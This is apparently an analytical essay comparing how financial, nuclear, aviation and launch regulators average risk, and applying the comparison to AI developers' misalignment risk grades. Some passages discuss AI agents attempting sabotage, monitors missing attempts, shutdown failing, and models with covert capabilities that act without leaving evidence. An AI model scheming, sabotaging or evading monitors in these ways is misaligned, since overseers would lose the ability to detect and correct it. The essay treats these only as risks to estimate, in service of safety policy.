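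Suppose an insurer covers one factory, with a 2% chance of a $50 million claim and otherwise no claim. The mean claim is $1 million. If the insurer wants another $400,000 for bearing the risk, it records $1.4 million before discounting and profit. IFRS 17 normally groups similar contracts, but a group can be a single contract, so an insurer with only this policy would still have to use the mean.

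An insurer with one policy has much more reason to demand a large risk adjustment than an insurer with many, even when the expected claim per policy is the same. For one factory with an expected claim of $1 million, the standard deviation is $7 million, seven times the mean. For 10,000 such factories with independent risks, the mean is $10 billion and the standard deviation is $700 million, only 7% of the mean.

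The insurer could have reached the same $1.4 million by raising the probability of a claim from 2% to 2.8%. Readers could not then tell whether the insurer believed the higher probability or was being cautious. IFRS 17 prevents this by requiring insurers to keep the estimate unbiased and show the margin separately. They must also disclose the confidence level that corresponds to their risk adjustment, so readers can compare how cautious insurers are.

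This design would also suit a safety case. Suppose an AI agent can cause a disaster only if it attempts sabotage, the monitor misses the attempt and the emergency shutdown fails. Three teams each estimate one of these probabilities and double it to be safe. The product of their estimates will be eight times too high, and readers cannot correct it without knowing what each team did. If the teams instead report unbiased estimates, the decision-maker can add one margin at the end.

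### Solvency II and events not in data

Solvency II, the EU's rules for keeping insurers solvent, has a similar design. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, quotes the Solvency II definition of "best estimate" as "the probability-weighted average of future cash-flows", adjusted for the time value of money, so the term means the mean. Insurers add a risk margin to this estimate, based on the cost of the capital that another insurer would need to take over their obligations.

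Solvency II also requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive the next year with a probability of 99.5%. It thus uses a mean to decide how much an insurer sets aside for claims, and an upper bound to set how much more the insurer needs in case claims turn out far worse.

An insurer can't calculate the mean from its past claims alone if some possible losses have never happened to it. The Gibraltar Financial Services Commission's *GFSC Guidance Note on Solvency 2 Technical Provisions and Internal Models* (2025) makes this point about the many insurers that project future claims from historical data. Regulators call the missing losses "events not in data". Some insurers call them "binary events" or "extreme events", but *Solvency II* (2014), a consultation paper from Britain's insurance regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), objected to these terms because the missing events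 need not be extreme or rare. For example, a court ruling could moderately increase all injury payments.

Insurers have three main ways to allow for such events. The first is to list scenarios and give each a probability and a cost. Suppose an insurer's records suggest future claims of $100 million, and its experts add three scenarios:

| Event not in the records | Probability | Extra claims | Contribution to the mean |
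|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable court ruling | 5% | $20 million | $1 million |
| New industrial disease | 1% | $200 million | $2 million |
| Software failure at many customers | 0.5% | $400 million | $2 million |

The best estimate rises to $105 million. The method shows where the $5 million allowance comes from, but the probabilities are mostly based on judgement. If the chance of a new disease were 3%, the allowance would rise to $9 million. The list also leaves out anything the experts haven't thought of.

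A quicker method is to add a percentage, called a loading, to the estimate from past claims. A loading of 5% would give the same $105 million. But the PRA considers a simple percentage inadequate unless the insurer can justify it. A loading also shrinks when past claims happen to be low, even though the missing events are no less likely. It would be useless to an AI developer that has never seen a severe failure, because 5% of zero is zero.

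The third method is to fit a curve to the records and use its tail to estimate what they leave out. Krvavych (2015) reports that Lloyd's 2011 guidance encouraged a version of this without giving a formula, and that insurers seemed to favour two approximations that assume a lognormal curve. He tests both and proposes an alternative that doesn't assume a particular distribution.

A simple calculation shows how the idea works. Suppose total claims follow a lognormal curve with spread σ, but the insurer's records represent only the lowest 99.5% of outcomes. The full mean is then the mean of the recorded part multiplied by

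0.995 ÷ Φ(2.576 − σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and 2.576 is the point with 99.5% of the probability below it. The formula adds 1.4% to the mean if σ is 0.5, 5.6% if σ is 1 and 39% if σ is 2. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which the insurer has to estimate from the same records that lack the worst outcomes. It also depends on the 99.5%, which nobody can read off the data. If the records represent only the lowest 99% of outcomes, the addition for a σ of 2 rises from 39% to 58%.

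Fitting a tail also means assuming that the missing events are larger versions of the recorded ones. That assumption doesn't hold for the invented AI service, whose failure probability is 100,000 times higher if its safety argument is wrong. No curve fitted to records from sound services would predict that increase. The service's engineers would do better to use the scenario method and treat "the safety argument is wrong" as an event not in the data.

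Some of the regulators' other warnings apply directly to AI developers:

- An insurer that removes outliers from its data has to allow for them in its estimate, unless it can show that similar events are impossible in future. A developer that excludes a test failure because it has fixed the cause should have to do the same.
- An insurer shouldn't base its estimates on an optimistic business plan. The Gibraltar regulator also tells insurers not to assume better results than in the past until they have shown that their improvements work. A developer might similarly be tempted to take credit for a monitor it hasn't tested.
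- An insurer that makes several small approximations has to check their combined effect, since each can look harmless on its own.

### Do the reasons apply to a single AI failure?

Lenders and insurers usually hold many contracts and see losses regularly, but an AI developer may be concerned with a disaster that could happen only once. Some reasons for using an expected value depend on this difference.

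One reason to require the expected value is that it predicts the total loss well when there are many independent contracts. This reason doesn't apply to a single disaster, which will either happen or not. But it can't be the only reason for the financial rules, because they also require the expected value for a single loan or policy. Even with many contracts, the prediction can be poor if the losses aren't independent. In the financial crisis, many mortgages failed together because house prices fell across the United States, and the standard setters responded by requiring expected losses more widely.

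Lenders can also check their estimates against experience. IFRS 9 requires them to review their methods regularly to reduce the difference between estimated and actual losses. A bank with 10,000 independent loans and an estimated default rate of 1% expects about 100 defaults a year, so 200 defaults in a year would show that the estimate was too low. A developer that estimates a 1% annual chance of a disaster can't check its estimate this way, because even 50 years without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the chance is 1% rather than 2%.

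A bank without enough data of its own can use the experience of similar lenders. An AI developer would learn less from other developers, since there are few of them and their systems may share the same weaknesses. An expected value for a rare AI failure will therefore be much harder to audit than one for a loan. The objection that companies have little basis for choosing between 1% and 5% is as strong here as it was for lawsuits.

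Another reason is that expected losses can be added up. The expected total for a group of loans is the sum of the expected losses on each, whether or not the loans are related. Most likely values and upper bounds don't generally add up. This reason still holds for AI. A government that wants to know the expected harm from all AI developers can add the developers' estimates even if their systems share a flaw. It would need to know about the flaw, though, to estimate the chance of several disasters at once.

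The expected value also changes whenever the probability does, so a developer judged by it would have a reason to reduce a risk from 2% to 1%, while one judged by the most likely outcome would not. This is true however many systems the developer runs.

The financial rules also assume that the company will pay for its losses, which may not be true of an AI disaster. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $10 million a year. IFRS 17 deals with a similar problem by forbidding insurers to reduce their reported liabilities for the chance that they won't pay. An AI developer should likewise count the full harm to everyone affected.

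A margin for risk is even more important for AI than for finance. A bank can cover one default with the interest from its other loans, but nothing comparable offsets a disaster that kills many people. Under IFRS 17, the insurer decides how much compensation it needs for bearing uncertainty, which is reasonable because the risk is its own. Most of the risk from a severe AI failure falls on people outside the company, so the developer shouldn't decide how large the margin is.

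## Which number do nuclear, aviation and space-launch regulators ask for?

American regulators of reactors, airliners and rocket launches all set limits on averages, but they average over different things. The NRC regulates reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airliners and commercial launches. In all three industries, most people at risk have no say in the design, so the regulator decides how much risk a company may impose on them.

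### The Reactor Safety Study

The first official estimates of reactor risk were guesses. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 report on an accident that could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, polled experts and put the probability at about 1 in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that no one "will ever know the exact magnitude".

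The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) replaced the poll with a calculation. Its analysts started from events such as a broken cooling pipe and traced what would follow, depending on which safety systems worked. They then worked out how each system could fail, multiplied the probabilities along each path to a melted core and added up the paths. For much of the study, they described their uncertainty with lognormal distributions, and they used the medians. The resulting median was about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

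There was too little operating experience to test this figure well. American reactors of the types in the study had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. The chance of such a record would be 99% if the core-melt rate were 1 in 20,000 per year, and still 82% if it were 1 in 1,000.

The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) had already objected to the medians in a draft, estimating that using them instead of means made the accident probabilities too low by a factor of about two. The uncertainty range in the published study supports a similar figure. The range runs from a fifth of the median to five times the median, and if those bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, the mean is 1.6 times the median, or about 1 in 12,000.

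The staff still thought the study's core-melt frequency was much too high. The analysts had often treated partial failures as complete ones, for example by assuming that a damaged pump would stop working altogether. Readers couldn't tell from the final number how far this pessimism offset the optimism of the medians. The staff also thought the analysts had left out severe earthquakes without a good reason.

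A factor of two would matter little if the study's uncertainty range were right, but a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it wasn't. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were too narrow, and they believed that the bounds on the accident probabilities were in general "greatly understated". They blamed a lack of data, poor statistics and the difficulty of estimating how often one cause would disable several systems at once. However, the study had not allowed for operators improvising during an accident, which made it too pessimistic in that respect.

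Wider error bounds raise the mean of a lognormal distribution but do not change its median. The table shows this effect for a median of 1 in 20,000.

| 95th percentile divided by median | Median core-melt frequency, per year | Mean core-melt frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 12,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 7,500 |
| 30 | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 2,400 |
| 100 | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 400 |

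The review group's main criticism could therefore be entirely correct without changing the published median at all.

The study also had defenders. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13, but argued that the mean was most likely 12 times too high. Both can be true if the median was too high by an even larger factor. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper comparing the study's predictions with the operating record, concluded that the predicted core-melt probability could not be too low. The record alone can't support that conclusion, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, far more than the world's reactors had completed by then. One member of Lewis's group doubted that the method could ever give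 high confidence in a core-melt probability well below the limit set by operating experience.

The NRC accepted the review group's findings in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It withdrew its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it wanted its staff to use the study's method more, for example to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, since an error matters less when it affects both sides of a comparison. The NRC did not allow staff to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision, and it required anyone who compared nuclear risks with other risks to show how uncertain the estimates were.

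### Why the NRC chose the mean

Ten weeks after that statement, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Two official inquiries then told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state more clearly how safe a reactor had to be. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a first set of numerical goals in 1980. The committee set limits on expected values because an expected value is a weighted average and so reflects at least some of the uncertainty.

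As further protection, the committee set both a goal and a higher limit that no plant could exceed, and used a coefficient of 1.2 to give extra weight to accidents that killed many people at once. If we apply this coefficient as an exponent, one accident with 1,000 early deaths counts as much as about 4,000 accidents with one early death each.

The nuclear industry's Atomic Industrial Forum also used means in its 1981 proposal. It proposed limiting the probability of serious core damage to 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and warned that a higher limit would be appropriate if analysts used more conservative estimates of risk. The limit and the statistic have to be chosen together. A reactor in the third row of the table above would have a median well below 1 in 10,000, but its mean would be about four times that limit.

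In 1982, the NRC published draft goals for comment, including a core-melt guideline of 1 in 10,000 per year. Nine commenters wanted the guideline to use means and three wanted medians. A few extreme assumptions hardly move a median, which is usually an advantage, but after the Lewis review this was also a reason to distrust it.

The NRC's final policy statement, published in 1986, adopted mean estimates for its goals on the risk of death, for two reasons.

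One reason was that cost-benefit analyses customarily use means. In its 1983 trial version of the policy, the NRC had valued each person-rem of radiation avoided at $1,000. (A person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people.) Suppose an accident would expose the public to 10 million person-rem, and a new valve would lower the accident's mean probability by 1 in 100,000 per year. On average, the valve would avoid 100 person-rem a year, worth $100,000. The same calculation with medians wouldn't give the average benefit, so the NRC couldn't compare the result with the price of the valve.

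The other reason was that the mean is the correct measure for comparing mortality risks. The policy says that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. The Reactor Safety Study lists 111,992 accidental deaths in the United States in 1969, about 1 for every 1,600 people, so a reactor could add a risk of up to 1 in 1.6 million per year. The background risk is a mean, because it is the number of deaths divided by the number of people. The matching figure for reactors is the mean number of deaths expected from them.

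In addition to the mean, the policy required analysts to estimate the important uncertainties, vary their assumptions and show which ones changed the result most. The NRC also wanted engineering arguments that did not depend on the probabilities. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, adds that the goals are targets to strive for rather than limits. A plant that misses one doesn't automatically have to close.

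### Regulatory Guide 1.174

The NRC applies the mean most directly when a plant's operator wants to change something covered by its licence. Regulatory Guide 1.174 (revision 3, 2018) sets guidelines for the mean frequency of core damage. An increase of less than 1 in a million per year counts as very small. The NRC will normally consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 per year if the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000 per year.

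Suppose an operator wants to test its emergency pumps less often, which would raise the mean core-damage frequency from 30 to 34 in a million per year. The NRC could accept an increase of 4 in a million, but it would also check that the plant kept several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and that the operator would monitor the effects.

The guide distinguishes three sources of uncertainty:

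- Parameter uncertainty is doubt about an input, such as how often a pump fails to start.
- Model uncertainty is doubt about how something works, such as how molten fuel would behave.
- Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the analysts have left something out.

The mean accounts for uncertainty about inputs, and for uncertainty about models if the analysts have included alternative models in the calculation. Analysts also have to account for shared uncertainty, such as when two identical pumps have the same unknown failure rate.

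The nuclear mean covers only the accidents included in the analysis, so it still assumes that the list of accidents is reasonably complete. In NUREG-1150, a later study of five plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that experience since 1975 had revealed new types of failure, such as leaking seals on the reactor's coolant pumps, and new ways for operators to stop an accident. The study plots each plant's mean and median core-damage frequency side by side, and advises caution with any frequency below 1 in 100,000 per year.

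If an AI developer claimed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, the figure would be far below that level and would be based on a much shorter history of analysis.

The NRC's advisory committee had suggested a way to rely less on very low probability estimates. It doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that core melts were much rarer than 1 in 10,000 per year, given the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. It therefore proposed a second limit, on the chance of a large radioactive release if the core did melt. A designer could not meet this limit by arguing that a core melt was extremely unlikely, so the plant would also need something like a strong containment building.

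### Aviation's average probability per flight hour

In aviation, "average" means an average over flights. The FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B (2024) explains how the maker of an airliner can show that its systems are safe enough. Engineers list the ways the systems could fail and classify each by its effect. A catastrophic failure condition, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board, must be "extremely improbable", meaning that its average probability is on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour or less. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is.

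The billion comes from a rough calculation:

1. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. System failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one in 10 million hours.
3. New designs should be no worse, so all catastrophic system failures together should stay below 1 in 10 million per hour.
4. If an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, each can have a hundredth of the total, or 1 in a billion.

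The number 100 was arbitrary. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have an expected accident rate of 1 in a million per hour from system failures alone, the same as the older aircraft's rate from all causes.

Engineers usually find the average for one condition by calculating its probability during a flight of typical length and dividing by the flight's length in hours. Suppose a fault in the landing system has a 2 in a billion chance of causing a crash on each flight. If the typical flight lasts four hours, the average is 0.5 in a billion per hour, which meets the target. On an aircraft that makes one-hour flights, the same fault averages 2 in a billion per hour, even though passengers face the same risk per flight.

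This average covers changes in risk during a flight, the effects of ageing parts, and differences between short and long flights. Calculating it does not require an uncertainty distribution for the failure probability. The FAA recognises that component failure rates are imprecise and expects engineers to allow for this in a way that doesn't compromise safety, but it doesn't prescribe a percentile or a mean. Two manufacturers could therefore use different margins and report the same number.

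Engineers don't calculate a probability for mistakes in software and other complex designs. They can measure how quickly a part wears out by observing thousands of copies, but a design mistake is in every copy from the first day. The FAA considers it infeasible to count the mistakes that remain after testing, and no test could last long enough to show a failure rate as low as 1 in a billion per hour.

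The FAA instead requires a development process whose strictness depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure usually has to meet the highest of five levels. Its developers trace every requirement to the code and back, and test whether each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Independent reviewers check much of the work. Meeting this level does not establish a failure probability for the software. The draft of IEC 61508 similarly accepts that nobody can generally quantify design mistakes.

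A claim of 1 in a billion for an aircraft system is thus an average over hardware failures, assuming the design is sound. It leaves out the doubt about certified claims that Bishop and colleagues want passengers' risk estimates to include. The safety record of earlier aircraft that went through a similar process can partly justify this omission. AI developers have no such record for their development practices, and training a model produces no list of requirements that a reviewer could trace into its weights.

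### What is the failure probability of a rocket that has never flown?

A new rocket is the regulated technology most like a new AI system. It is complex, it has little or no operating record, and its developer usually has a detailed argument for why it will work. It could also easily fail, so the FAA can't require a very low probability of failure without stopping most new rockets.

Section 450.101 of the FAA's launch regulations limits the expected number of casualties among the public to 1 in 10,000 per launch, where a casualty is a death or serious injury. The chance that any one member of the public becomes a casualty must not exceed 1 in a million. Workers at neighbouring launch sites have separate, looser limits.

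Ignoring debris that falls as planned, the expected number of casualties is

probability of failure × average number of casualties if the rocket fails

Launch analysts calculate the risk separately for each type of failure and moment of flight, because a rocket that explodes over the ocean threatens fewer people than one that turns towards a city.

Section 450.131 covers the probability of failure. If a rocket has flown fewer than two times, the estimate must account for the outcomes of all previous flights of rockets "developed and launched in similar circumstances". Once the rocket has flown twice, the estimate must account for all its own flights in a statistically valid way. The regulation doesn't prescribe a formula, but the company can't simply use its engineers' best guess or leave out a failure because it has fixed the cause.

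Suppose a new company's engineers think their first rocket has a 5% chance of failing, but 10 of 20 comparable first flights by other companies failed. If this rocket fails, falling debris will cause 0.0004 casualties on average. The engineers' estimate gives an expected 0.05 × 0.0004 casualties, or 0.2 in 10,000, which is a fifth of the limit of 1 in 10,000. The failure rate of the comparable flights gives 0.5 × 0.0004, or 2 in 10,000, which is twice the limit.

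We can use the uniform prior again to update the estimate after each flight. After n successes, the mean probability of failure is 1/(n + 2), which also gives a 50% chance of failure on the first flight.

| Previous flights of this rocket | Estimated chance of failure | Expected casualties per 10,000 launches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.0 |
| One success | 33% | 1.3 |
| Two successes | 25% | 1.0 |
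| Ten successes | 8% | 0.3 |

The rocket meets the limit only after two successful flights. The most likely value is zero after any unbroken run of successes, so if that value were used, the rocket would meet the limit after one successful flight.

The company can meet the limit without waiting for a better record by choosing a route over emptier areas. If that reduces the average harm from a failure to 0.0002 casualties, the FAA can license the first flight even with a 50% chance of failure.

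The result depends heavily on which rockets count as similar. Suppose new companies made 12 of the 20 first flights and had 9 failures, while established companies made the other 8 and had 1 failure. The estimated chance of failure is then 75% for a new company and 12.5% for an established one. On the original route, the expected number of casualties is 3 in 10,000 for the new company and 0.5 in 10,000 for the established one. A new company that has hired most of its engineers from an established rival could argue for either figure.

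The expected value is also the same for a 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty and a 1 in a million chance of 100. The FAA therefore has an additional rule for rare disasters. An operator can meet it by showing that no reasonably foreseeable type of failure, in any significant period of flight, would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. Otherwise the operator generally needs a system that can end the flight safely, or a rocket with enough demonstrated reliability. Because these expected casualties are calculated as if the failure had happened, an overconfident estimate of the rocket's reliability can't lower them.

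The same approach could apply to the invented AI service. Its engineers are 90% confident in their safety argument, but suppose the arguments for 4 of 20 comparable services were found to be flawed in their first year. The chance of a flaw would then be 20% instead of 10%, and the expected failure probability would rise from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500. The company could compensate by limiting the damage from each failure. If a failure costs $10 million because the service can move large sums, capping those sums at $100,000 per task would reduce the expected loss from about $20,000 to about $200 per task.

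Both parts of this method are harder to apply to AI. A failed launch is usually obvious within minutes, but a flawed safety argument may go unnoticed for years, so the record of similar services would look better than it should. A launch company also knows roughly how far debris can travel, while the developer of an AI agent with internet access may not be able to give a comparable limit on the harm.

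### How the three approaches differ

| | Reactors | Airliners | Rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator averages | Accident frequency, over the analysts' uncertainty about it | Chance of failure per hour, over flights | Number of casualties, over the possible outcomes of a launch |
| Allowance for uncertainty | The mean, plus a review of the range and the main assumptions | A margin chosen by the manufacturer | An analysis that accounts for all known sources of uncertainty |
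| When data run out | Independent layers of protection | A strict development process | The record of similar rockets and limits on the harm |

None of the three regulators relies on the most likely value. The mean, which the nuclear regulator asks for, is the closest to the expected failure probability for a safety case because it is an average over an uncertainty distribution. The NRC adopted it after seeing that a median could stay the same while confidence in the analysis fell sharply.

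The airliner and rocket examples also show that when a failure probability for part of a system would be guesswork, a regulator can require something else, provided there is evidence that the substitute works. Decades of flights support aviation's development process, and the launch rules rely on the physics of falling debris. An AI developer who wants to offer a development process or a damage limit instead of a failure probability would need comparable evidence.

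## What do AI companies and AI rules report now?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the risk of a catastrophe from its AI in words such as "very low". Readers have to guess which probabilities these words cover, whereas regulators of nuclear reactors, airliners and rockets set numerical limits.

The series of grades began with a pilot report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) on misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) calls the pilot the first safety case by a frontier developer for this kind of risk. The pilot took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine possible routes to catastrophe.

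Anthropic has since graded the risk in several kinds of document. It published a report on possible sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April. The next two grades are in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published with those models. *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes the July grade in full. The August grade comes from a company-wide risk report described in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

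| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
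| August 2026 | Anthropic's models as of mid-July | Low |

Anthropic reported that the risk rose in April but still graded it "very low". Nobody outside the company can tell whether the risk rose by 10% or a hundredfold.

Anthropic raised the grade in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. The August report covers the period up to 15 July, nine days before the Opus 5 card appeared. The two grades therefore apply to nearly the same moment, and they differ mostly because Anthropic's beliefs changed.

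Anthropic also changed what the grade covers. In February, its definition of the threat included innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations. The August definition excludes them, according to thezvi in another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. A narrower definition should lower the risk if nothing else changes, so under a constant definition the increase may be larger than the step from "very low" to "low" suggests.

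### Expected harm behind the grades

Anthropic's grades are words, but the company reasons about them with expected values. In a footnote, its company-wide *Risk Report* from February (2026) considers AI models that make a global catastrophe 50% more likely. It concludes that the expected harm from this increase is about half the expected harm from the catastrophe itself. For example, if the catastrophe had a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the models, they would add 1 in 2,000, assuming the catastrophe does the same harm either way.

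In August, Anthropic made expected harm the definition of risk. As thezvi explains, the company defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards don't prevent. It then splits the main part of this risk by the kind of misalignment that could cause it:

- misalignment that Anthropic already knows about
- unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations
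- unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances

For each kind, the expected harm is

probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

This formula uses the mean, so Anthropic has in effect chosen an estimator. But Anthropic fills in the formula with words rather than numbers. It calls unknown misalignment in a wide range of situations "very unlikely" and its safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm.

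Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 10,000 and "somewhat likely" safeguards to mean that they would prevent 80% of the harm. Multiplying 0.0001 by the remaining 0.2 gives 2 in 100,000. Another reader takes the same words to mean 5% and 55%, and gets 0.05 × 0.45, or about 2%. The second result is more than a thousand times the first, though neither reader has obviously misread the words. The gap is this large because the readers disagree about two phrases and the differences multiply, whereas the planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion disagreed about only one phrase.

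Much of the August argument also depends on one claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning an ability to plan or act without leaving evidence that Anthropic would notice. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. We can therefore treat it like the safety argument of the invented AI service. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe in a year is 1 in 100,000 if the claim is true and 1 in 100 if it is false. The expected probability depends on how confident Anthropic is in the claim:

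- With 99.9% confidence, it is 0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1 in 50,000.
- With 95% confidence, it is 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 2,000.

The expected probability is about 25 times higher in the second case, but the most likely value is 1 in 100,000 in both.

Something similar seems to have happened in August. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a grade of "very low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also reports, but it raised the grade to "low" because it had become less certain. thezvi's summary attributes this to an abundance of caution. If risk means expected harm, however, "low" would be the correct estimate rather than a cautious one, because the expected value includes doubt about the arguments. "Very low" would be the estimate for someone who knew that the arguments were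 sound.

Another reason the grade could not have stayed at "very low" is that Anthropic separately rates the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned as "low". As thezvi points out, total expected harm can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the total must be at least "low". Using numbers would have made this obvious to anyone at Anthropic.

Anthropic has handled uncertainty in two ways. In February, it graded the risk from new types of chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", stating the estimate and the uncertainty separately. In August, it factored its uncertainty about misalignment into the grade itself. Either practice can work, but a reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell which one Anthropic followed. IFRS 17 avoids this problem by requiring insurers to show the margin for risk separately.

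### What is lost without numbers?

thezvi thinks there is no strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, and would be inclined to call the August risk "medium". This could be a disagreement with Anthropic about the probability of a catastrophe. It could also be a disagreement about what to call a probability on which the two agree. A number for each grade would settle which.

The lack of numbers also makes outside review harder. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the February report on automated research, a scenario in which AI does so much of the research in a field that progress becomes dangerously fast. Anthropic had graded the risk "very low", and METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support that grade. METR's updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, reaches the same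 conclusion.

METR's verdict doesn't imply that the risk is higher than "very low", because an inadequate argument can still have a true conclusion. But readers can't calculate a new risk estimate from the verdict. If Anthropic had claimed a probability of 1 in 100,000 with 99% confidence, METR could have said how much confidence the evidence supports, and readers could have calculated the new expected value.

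Verbal grades of risk can't be added up across developers, because the same grade can stand for very different probabilities. For each threat, Anthropic reports both the risk that its systems add to the risk from other developers and the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. Suppose "very low" means 1 in 1,000 per year for one developer. Ten such developers would cause an expected 0.01 catastrophes per year, or one per century, which few people would call very low. If "very low" instead means 1 in 10 million per year, the ten together would cause an expected one catastrophe per million years.

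The summary table in the February report also gives no period for its grades, and Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months. If each grade covers six months and "very low" means 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. A reader who assumes the grade covers the models' whole future would get 0.1%.

Nobody can score the grades for accuracy later, either. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against "very low", but its absence would be unsurprising whether the probability was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 million. For more frequent events, such as safeguard failures, a developer's estimates could be scored if it gave percentages in advance. For example, The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. If Anthropic had previously estimated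 the chance that one of its safeguards was not running where it should be, this discovery would have tested that estimate. Testing how well the filters work would not, because the filters have to be on during such a test.

Verbal grades are somewhat useful because they rank risks, but the ranking is not always clear. Readers can tell from the grade of "low" in August that Anthropic considers the risk higher than it did in July. In February, however, Anthropic graded sabotage "very low but not negligible" and automated research just "very low". Leaving out "but not negligible" may mean that the second risk is negligible, or it may mean nothing.

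The IASB gave "probable" a fixed meaning by defining it. A developer could do the same for "very low" by stating a probability range, the period it covers and whether the range applies to the mean.

### Scores for capabilities, words for risks

AI companies do publish precise numbers, but usually for what a model can do. The August report gives results from CoBench, a test in which models must find the causes of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. An internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

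These figures show how far the models are from a capability that worries Anthropic, but not how likely a catastrophe would be at 62.8% or 85%.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) looked at public attempts to estimate AI risk, including documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found that these were largely limited to measuring capabilities. They argue that a capability is a source of risk, so its score is an input to a risk calculation, and the output has to be a likelihood and an amount of harm. Most of these researchers work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks.

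To get from one to the other, they recommend building a risk model in two stages. Analysts first write out the steps that lead from a dangerous capability to actual harm. They then estimate how likely each step is and how much harm would follow. Here is a small invented example for cyberattacks:

1. 200 criminal groups try to use an AI model for an attack each year.
2. The safeguards fail to stop 5% of them, so 10 groups get help from the model.
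3. An attack succeeds 12% of the time with the model and 8% of the time without it, so the model causes an extra 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 successful attacks a year.
4. A successful attack costs $50 million on average, so the model adds $20 million of expected damage a year.

A capability test is relevant only to the 12% in the third step. If the model's test score rose from 60% to 80%, someone would still have to estimate how that affects real attacks, which also depend on the attackers and their targets.

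The analysts would also have to choose an estimator for each input. Suppose they think the safeguards most likely let 5% of the groups through, but there is a 10% chance that somebody publishes a way around them, which would let 80% through. The mean is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%. Using it raises the expected damage from $20 million to $50 million a year, so a model built from most likely values would understate the expected damage by more than half.

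Touzet and colleagues also argue that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because safety cases don't aim to estimate the likelihood and severity of risks. That is true when a case's objective is stated in words, but a developer would have to estimate a likelihood to show that it met the numerical limit that Buhl and colleagues sketch. The two views are compatible in practice, since Touzet and colleagues want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases.

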